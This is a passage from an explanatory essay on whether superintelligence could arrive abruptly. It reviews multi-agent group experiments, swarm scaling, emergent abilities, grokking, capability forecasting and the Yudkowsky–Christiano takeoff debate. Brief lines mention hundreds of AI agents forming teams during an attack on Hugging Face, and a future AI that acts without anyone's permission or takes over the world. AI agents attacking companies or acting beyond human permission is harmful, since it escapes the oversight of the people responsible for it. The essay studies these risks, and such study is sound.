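| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis, the patchwork paper's example, gained the most from using a group. A single agent followed one lead after another and examined too little, while a group could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather and combine materials, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. In a centralised group, one agent handled the recipe, another checked supplies that all the agents could already see, and a third did the only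 necessary work. Across all the tasks, using a group had an average effect close to zero.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The effect on results was smaller. Independent groups failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%. Decentralised groups had no one in charge and did about as well as single agents, so a network may not need a leader as long as its members check one another's work.

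Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to coordinate better than people, because they can exchange messages very quickly and may be copies of the same model. They suggest that a network's intelligence may grow with the number of agents and how densely they are connected. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, communication added a lot of work. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task and a hybrid group about 44, and success stopped improving beyond roughly 0.4 messages per turn.

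The experiments also give some reason to doubt the sudden route. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within centralised groups and tested them on web research. With all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong workers also beat a group of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. These results cover only one type of task, but they suggest that a better orchestrator may not achieve much until the agents beneath it are good.

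The published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), takes its title from another result. Extra agents tended to help when a single agent succeeded less than about 45% of the time, and to hurt when it did better than that. The threshold is the point at which two terms in a statistical model cancel out:

threshold = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 in standardised units, or about 45% success

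Given the data, the first of those numbers could be zero, so the threshold is much less certain than it looks. Even so, the rule's predicted direction was correct in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the two software benchmarks. If the rule holds, groups would lose their advantage on any given task as models improve but keep it on tasks that are still hard, which is where a new general ability would show.

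Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a group of three that used the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. With its output capped, the group did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the group lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the group at best matched the single agent in those two cases, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

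This group was badly built, as Yang and Shi acknowledge. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent departed from about three-quarters of its orders to change a record. The result is therefore weaker evidence about well-designed teams, but it may be more relevant to an unplanned network, where agents could easily know little about one another's tools.

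In a Stanford experiment on reasoning about text, a single agent also almost always matched or beat five kinds of team given equal computation, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The researchers attribute this to the risk of losing information at every handover. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and they gained more when the underlying models were weak.

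These experiments only partly test the patchwork hypothesis. A patchwork would draw its strength from differences between its members, but the groups mostly consisted of copies of one model, and in Kim and colleagues' tests the single agent had every tool that the group had. The evidence on mixed groups is inconsistent. When Kim and colleagues mixed models on web research, centralised groups did 12.6 points worse on average than groups of only the stronger model, and decentralised groups did 2 points better. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* reports that researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that teams of different models with complementary strengths outperformed uniform ones.

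Trade between agents, which the economic argument relies on, is also still difficult for the smaller models. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks that required several agents. They succeeded at 50% to 100% of survival tasks but only 8% to 46% of trading tasks.

### Do swarms add intelligence or only speed?

Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was running about 10,000 at once, in an 88-hour effort that it said had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, objects that the number of agents doesn't measure what the additional ones contributed. He argues that large groups of agents working in parallel are useful mainly for speed and much less for solving harder problems.

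Naam's argument depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes 4 times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic growth is slower still, since each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. If that amount were five points on a test, going from ten agents to a billion would add 40 points. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic growth or worse, but he says there is less of it than he would like and that better ways of dividing up problems could improve the returns.

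Other researchers have found that adding agents can make a group perform worse. NTT Research and Harvard used a game in which each agent sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which four of 50 agents spent 11 minutes appointing somebody to fertilise one block of wheat.

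The best reply to this evidence is that most of it concerns agents that nobody had trained to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with shared objectives and tools for sending messages. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. The newer ones can form teams without instructions, as hundreds of them did during the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If training improves cooperation, tests of agents without that training underestimate how well agents can work together.

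Some direct evidence also suggests that groups of agents can do more than save time. In September 2026, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. According to Understanding AI, the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks, and the single agent could not complete one task at all. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress. *AutoSwarm* (2026) found gains of 10 to 15 percentage points on long command-line tasks with three models, though some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

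Other results from the companies that build swarms fit Naam's view better. Anthropic found that most of the benefit for Claude Opus 5.5 came with the increase from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time. Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI and so has more reason than most people to praise them, said he would not give the group approach even 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. He credited the underlying model, and he thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000.

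Even if a group of agents can do nothing its members couldn't eventually do alone, its speed can matter a great deal, because it may meet deadlines that nobody else can. Economists use a parameter λ to describe how well work divides among people, where N workers finish a task N^λ times as fast as one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for human teams. If that holds for 1,000 agents, they would work about 32 to 126 times as fast as one agent and finish a year of its work in 3 to 12 days.

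### From general ability to superintelligence

A patchwork AGI might be no better than a competent person at any one task, which is far short of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. A large company has a wider range of abilities than any of its employees, but people don't call it superintelligent. A network of agents at about human level would resemble such a company, although it could be much faster and cheaper.

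Adding more agents would not necessarily close the gap. Suppose a million agents match the members of a 10,000-person organisation in ability and pace, and divide their work equally well. With a hundred times as many members, the agents would be about 10 to 25 times as fast under Ord's values for λ, though this extrapolates far beyond any group that researchers have tested. The agents would also be only faster, unless they could find ideas that the people would never have reached. Genewein and colleagues' route looks more promising than the patchwork here, because its members are already AGIs at the start and might keep improving individually.

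General ability could also come from a collection of specialists. Kilov imagines modules that are each superhuman in their own field, as AlphaGo was in Go. If there were one for nearly every field, the collection would meet most of the definition of superintelligence without containing an AGI. It could still fail at work that crosses several fields, where one mediocre step can spoil the result. Someone would also have to build each specialist, and the existence of superhuman systems in most fields would give people plenty of warning before anything linked them together.

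## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow or are adjusted?

People would get much less warning if new abilities appeared abruptly within a single model. In Vinge's scenario, researchers change a few settings and a useless system becomes superhuman. Nobody has recorded a jump that large, but researchers have recorded many smaller ones, and since 2022 they have argued about how many are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

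### Abilities that appear with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in the smaller models. In one example, a test of simple arithmetic such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero through several tenfold increases in training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

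Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

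So people who knew the model well misjudged what it lacked, which fits Vinge's story, but the change was too large to be a casual adjustment. The next smaller PaLM model had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the computation to train. With no model between the two, we also can't tell whether the score jumped at some point or rose steadily.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in methods for improving a model's performance. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Extra training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, but helped at about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. A combination of components that fails with one model may therefore work with its successor. Fairthorne's warning to Good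 about experiments on nets with too few components was similar.

### Grokking

A network can also acquire an ability late in training, without any change to its size or settings. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. A network trained on half of this table answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and became almost perfect only near a million. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

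A developer who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had merely memorised its examples. Training the same model for longer did produce a new ability, but Power and colleagues chose conditions that made the delay extreme. For this demonstration they left out weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's parameters small and that helped their networks generalise. The delay was also longest when the network had barely enough examples. With more examples, its scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems tended to rise together.

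Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the mathematical tasks where it was first found. Grokking therefore seems to depend heavily on how a network is trained. It is also a narrow kind of surprise, since the network learned the rest of a table that its developers were trying to teach it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

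Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has L steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only when every step is right, then:

P(whole answer right) = p^L

The table works this out for an answer of 30 steps. The last column adds a perfect checker and ten independent tries.

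| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer right | Right at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% | 35% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% | 91% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% | over 99.9% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At 80% accuracy per step, a model has an 88% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then seem to lack the ability entirely.

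Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models, whose ability to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones had appeared to jump. When they counted the corrections each answer needed, instead of marking it right or wrong, the same answers showed smooth improvement. When they kept the right-or-wrong marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, scored above chance.

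They also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer. The other gives full credit if the model ranks the correct option first and none otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can turn a failure into a success. On the multiple-choice tests they checked, the jumps disappeared when they used a score that also reflects how much probability the model gives the right option.

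Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, models assigned more probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their scores were still near chance. But Wei and colleagues could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise. The critique shows that something improves smoothly beneath many jumps, but turning it into a forecast takes further work.

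### When only complete success counts

The strict rule, which counts only complete success, is sometimes the right one. An attacker who needs 30 steps to break into a computer network gains nothing if the 29th fails, and a proof with one false step is invalid. In such cases the jump in effects is real, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

How sharp the jump is also depends on who uses the answer. A person who can correct mistakes gets some value from 28 right steps out of 30, so the benefit grows gradually. An AI agent working alone has nobody to correct its mistakes. If it can check its results and try again, the jump is steeper. In the table, the chance of success within ten tries rises from about 1% at 80% accuracy per step to 91% at 95% accuracy. The combinations that make AI systems more capable can therefore also make their progress look more sudden.

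Some jumps remain even when the scoring rule changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this possibility. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines chance details such as a network's starting values. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The groups remained distinct under a continuous score.

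As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold in the number of layers, where the successful group abruptly appeared, but it came well before the size at which most models succeeded.

They found something similar with a 500-million-parameter language model. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The failing copies scored low partly because they had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer.

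These experiments are closer to Vinge's scenario of a startled researcher than the comparisons between model sizes are. Somebody could retrain a model on the same data, with the same settings, and get an ability that the previous version lacked. Training a leading model many times is too expensive, so its developer would not know how much the ability depended on chance. However, the evidence comes from narrow skills in small or partly reset models, and larger models succeeded more reliably in both experiments.

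Larger models also seem less sensitive to their training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), about 8% of randomly chosen training settings gave near-best results for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. If this trend continues at much larger sizes, a small adjustment to the settings is less likely to transform a leading model than a tiny model.

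### Can anyone forecast the jumps?

Developers try to predict a large model's abilities from smaller or partly trained ones. They usually start with the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but the smaller models have to be well tuned for the trend to show. Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Even then, small errors grew as they extended the trend to larger models.

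A good forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of any particular ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising sharply. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested how well the loss predicts whether a partly trained model will solve a given problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the loss scored 0.58, while those from a separate network that examined the model's internal activity scored 0.79.

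More detailed measurements make abilities easier to forecast. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well models predicted each word of expert solutions to problems. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. Forecasts from these measurements had roughly half the error of existing methods over an 18-fold increase in training computation. In tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that how well a model predicted the text of the right answer remained informative even when its answers were almost all wrong.

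In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network's error was about four times as high on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

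Many of these scores do not vary much, so an average error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, always guessing the average score from earlier runs gives an error of 3.9 points, and the network only reduced this to 2.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reduced the error from 7.0 points to 5.3. The network could also have a low average error and still miss a rare large jump, which is the case that matters most here.

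Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a jump in ability would happen. The ability was induction, in which a model notices a repeated sequence and continues it as before. Induction depends on an earlier ability to keep track of the previous word. Howe measured when the internal mechanism for that earlier ability formed, and forecast that induction would follow 825 to 1,125 training steps later. The forecasts were right for 10 out of 10 models on one new kind of training run and 9 out of 10 on another. A warning based on the loss came only about 50 steps ahead, and early improvements in the models' behaviour were almost no help in predicting the timing.

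But the method could easily give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which tracking the previous word was useful in itself, and blocked induction from forming. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs, while a rule that also required an early sign of copying behaviour gave none. The models were tiny, mostly with two layers, and Howe already knew which mechanism to look for. Nobody has a list of the mechanisms behind the abilities that would make up general intelligence.

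Leading AI models are not yet good at forecasting how scores will change during a run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on this task. Across eight sources of data, neither did better overall than assuming that the latest score would stay the same. When scores were flat, the models wrongly predicted gains. Warnings of a jump would be most useful during flat stretches, but people will soon ignore a forecaster that keeps giving false ones.

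All of these methods require someone to choose an ability in advance and have a way to measure it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that people probably don't know the full range of tasks language models can do. An ability that nobody has thought to test could improve smoothly for years and still surprise people when they discover it.

### One test and a whole index

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

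The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction probably explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, excluding them would have raised the first score to only about 9%.

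Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number, moved much more steadily. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the pace since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and a later Epoch estimate puts it at 14. The index rose much more slowly before April 2024, so its pace can change, but the latest rise was close to the recent trend.

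Both results make sense if the score on a single test follows an S-shaped curve as general ability improves:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the index, m is the index at which a model solves half of the problems, and k sets how steep the curve is. A curve that passes through 5% at 150 and 97.6% at 167 has k ≈ 0.39 and m ≈ 157.5. It gives less than 1% at an index of 145, 27% at 155, 72% at 160 and 95% at 165. If the index rises 16 points a year, the rise from 27% to 72% would take less than four months. Because the curve is determined by the two known scores, it illustrates how test scores can rise steeply while the index rises steadily, but it doesn't show that Tier 4 scores followed that path. The curve is steepest when a test's problems are similar in difficulty, because models then start to solve most of them at about the same time.

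An index can also hide an important jump in one ability. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and the score on one of them, a test of breaking into computer networks, rises from 5% to 95% while the others stay the same. The average rises by only 2.25 points. Epoch's method is more elaborate, but any single number leaves out most of the detail. Hu and colleagues likewise point out that language models' average scores over many tasks tend to change smoothly, while scores on individual tasks improve, stall or get worse. An index also leaves out any ability that its tests don't measure. Relying on a single test has its own weakness, because changing the harness can change the score, as with ARC-AGI-3.

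### From one ability to nearly all of them

Superintelligence spans nearly every field, so a jump in one ability would not amount to it. The recorded jumps are narrow and occurred at different model sizes. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 could add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits, and the Word in Context benchmark required a model with 540 billion. If abilities appear at different sizes like this, any one of them may be a surprise while overall ability grows gradually.

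Many abilities could jump at about the same time if they all depended on one thing that improved. Accuracy per step is a plausible candidate, because almost every long task needs it. Under the simple formula above, raising it from 99% to 99.9% would increase the success rate from 74% to 97% on a 30-step task, from 5% to 74% on a 300-step task, and from practically zero to 5% on a 3,000-step task. Success would therefore jump on short tasks before long ones, even with a shared cause. A developer who tested tasks of several lengths could see this happening, unless accuracy improved so much at once that there was no chance to test in between.

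## Would the last missing piece cause a sudden leap?

If AI systems lacked only one part, supplying it could improve many abilities at once. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the simplest version of this idea, in which one key insight turns AI systems from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into truly intelligent ones, and they go from far below human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between.

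The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, began the best-known argument about this in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, each making others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and then the railway. Nobody could name the moment it happened. Yudkowsky thought human-like AI would become superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

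Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That looks less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has been the main defender of gradual progress since then, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Chimpanzees, aeroplanes and reactors

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, which he discusses in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a written debate. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so humans can't have many that chimpanzees lack. Yet humans can build a nuclear power station, which requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and chimpanzees can do none of this. Natural selection favoured chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brain turned out to be good at these other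 things too, without having been selected for them. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to something like a chimpanzee's brain must have brought a huge range of abilities with it. If brains can change like this, AI designs may be able to as well.

Alexander estimates that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. He also notes that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals spread, and 1.4% of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. On that scale, human-level AI would follow chimpanzee-level AI within a year, though he calls the comparison very forced.

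Yudkowsky also points to inventions that needed every part before they worked. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were gliders, which flew but could not keep themselves in the air, rather than slower versions of their first powered aeroplane. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. The first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but a reactor in that state produces very little power.

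The reactor shows how a tiny change in one quantity can have an enormous effect. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, the number after n generations is:

N(n) = N(0) × kⁿ

When k is 0.999, about 0.005% of the original number remains after 10,000 generations. When k is 1.001, the number has grown about 22,000-fold.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a closer example of combined algorithms. It did far better than specialists expected, even though its predecessor had already surprised them. Yudkowsky supposes that most of its ideas had precedents elsewhere in the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them. He argues that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights would not necessarily have 95% of the finished system's ability.

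He applies the same reasoning to AGI with an invented example. Chimpanzees have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills, and he supposes that adding some capacity for reflection makes a human. If somebody assembled the equivalent parts in a machine, they could make it 100 times larger by adding chips and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster. The example illustrates what a last missing piece might be, but isn't evidence that reflection is all that separates humans from chimpanzees.

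### A slightly worse version first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to develop than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, and would affect economic growth and military power almost as much. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that AI had already changed.

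Christiano turns this into a forecast that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows roughly 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be extremely fast by ordinary economic standards, but people would have time to see it happening.

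The forecast depends partly on money. If somebody could raise a certain sum to build an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would probably have been worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, because the earlier investor would have had six months of huge profits. Christiano expects sudden jumps mainly in neglected fields, where nobody has paid for the intermediate steps, and he thinks large investment will fill most of these gaps in AI. But he thinks a fast takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are prevented by something other than limits on its abilities, and later change their minds.

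Christiano thinks developers usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal, and he considers this timing the important question. His example in 2021 was Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, which he considered too weak to be useful. He expected a series of slightly better assistants that would make programming much faster long before superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Coding assistants have since improved through many releases, as Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky had never denied that useful, weaker systems would come first.

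Yudkowsky thinks such systems may not affect the economy much. Regulations and slow adoption could keep them out of most industries. A perfect translation program, for example, would leave legal barriers to trade and migration in place. He expects world output to grow at its ordinary rate until a far more capable AI can act without anyone's permission. Christiano's economic forecast could therefore fail even if AI abilities improve smoothly. Yudkowsky also asks what kind of AI would be general enough to double the economy in four years but unable to build a better AI, and why nobody would develop a more capable one during those years.

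Christiano replies that output is only one possible measure. He is willing to forecast gradual progress in jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and is sceptical if Yudkowsky can't propose another that captures what he cares about.

His answer to the chimpanzee argument is that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology, so a simple change could improve that ability enormously. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it opens one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions. AI companies want useful systems, so they are much less likely to overlook a simple change that would make their products ten times better.

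Christiano adds that this explanation limits how far the chimpanzee evidence should move anyone. Suppose that, before looking at evolution, somebody who expects smooth AI progress gives his explanation a probability p. They should then have expected a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans with a probability of at least p. Seeing the jump can multiply the odds of sudden AI progress by no more than:

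1 / p

If p is one quarter, the odds can rise at most fourfold, so someone who started at 20% should end no higher than 50%. Yudkowsky replies that explanations for awkward evidence should often be given a low prior probability. If p is only 1%, the same evidence could multiply the odds by up to 100.

Yudkowsky also says that the human brain proves that a small addition can make an animal far more general, whatever natural selection favored. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that AI developers will find the whole addition in one step. They test for general ability and can make money from a limited form of it, so they have reasons to stop at intermediate stages that evolution passed over.

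After reviewing the debate, Alexander gave the chimpanzee argument less weight and mostly sided with Christiano. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability of Christiano's version of a slow takeoff fell about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In a separate survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky. These results measure opinion, and better evidence may not come in time because, as Alexander points out, both views predict steady progress until the point where Yudkowsky expects it to end.

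### A different kind of algorithm

Much of the evidence for gradual progress comes from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes doubts that this evidence applies to the algorithm that will produce superintelligence. He expects that algorithm to work more like the human brain, and thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that all learn in much the same way. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome. The same basic design enabled people to survive on the African savannah and later to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody yet knows how the cortex does this, so he concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered.

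Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level AGI of this kind, and that training would take about a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligent at two years or less. At the low end, a system could go from one to the other within a week, during a single training run. He bases these guesses on his view of what the brain computes.

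He expects most of the work to come before anybody is impressed, because a brain-like algorithm would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. Language models, by contrast, gain a lot of ability early by imitating human text, though he thinks this method has a ceiling around existing human knowledge.

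The new algorithm would also attract little attention or money until it could do things that language models couldn't. As language models improve, that standard rises, so an algorithm could get closer to superintelligence while still looking unimpressive. But if language models reach AGI first, a jump from inconsequential systems to very capable ones will no longer be possible.

If such a powerful algorithm exists, why has nobody found it? Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, but he gives examples of it happening, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize. A problem can resist years of work and still turn out to have a simple answer.

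A stronger objection is that the first version would probably be inefficient. A company could run it in a large data centre, perhaps combined with a language model, and use it well before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some lasting bottleneck let the algorithm do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

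Inefficiency is a plausible bottleneck, since making an algorithm a thousand times more efficient might take years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says it is somewhat misleading to believe that many small algorithmic improvements have made language models far more efficient. To the extent that this is true, he attributes the improvements to language models' dependence on large amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like algorithm would not share. But that assumes the first working version would need little computation, which is the point in dispute.

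### How rare are large jumps?

Both sides can find inventions that suit their case. Yudkowsky chooses Bitcoin and nuclear weapons, while Christiano chooses ships and chess programs. A search across many technologies is harder to bias this way. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced a collection of arguments for a jump near AGI. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but she knew that many people who had thought about the question disagreed, and she suspected she was missing something.

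In its collection, AI Impacts measures each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. The result depends on judgement, because someone has to choose which past trend to extend.

AI Impacts had verified only around five jumps of more than about ten years' progress on measures that people naturally care about, and knew of several other likely cases. The verified jumps came from nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and it considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. The search was unfinished, and estimating the probability of a jump would also require knowing how many technologies were searched. The count excludes measures that start at zero, on which even something as unimportant as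 the first scooter of a new brand is an infinite jump.

To match ten years of progress, a single advance would have to raise Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities by about 150 points, almost nine times the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

AI Impacts considers the argument from human evolution weak. It gives the same reply as Christiano and adds that human success may depend more on groups than on individual intelligence, because language lets people share what they discover. If so, the closest AI equivalent would be a network of agents that share discoveries, rather than one very capable model. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans proved far better than apes at abilities that evolution had been selecting for, at least indirectly.

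AI Impacts also considered the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it could bring most of the benefit in a single step. It replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. To change its mind, it would need good evidence that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. Byrnes's argument about the cortex addresses only the first condition. If today's learning methods already contain the right algorithm, further progress may depend mostly on better hardware, which would usually make it gradual.

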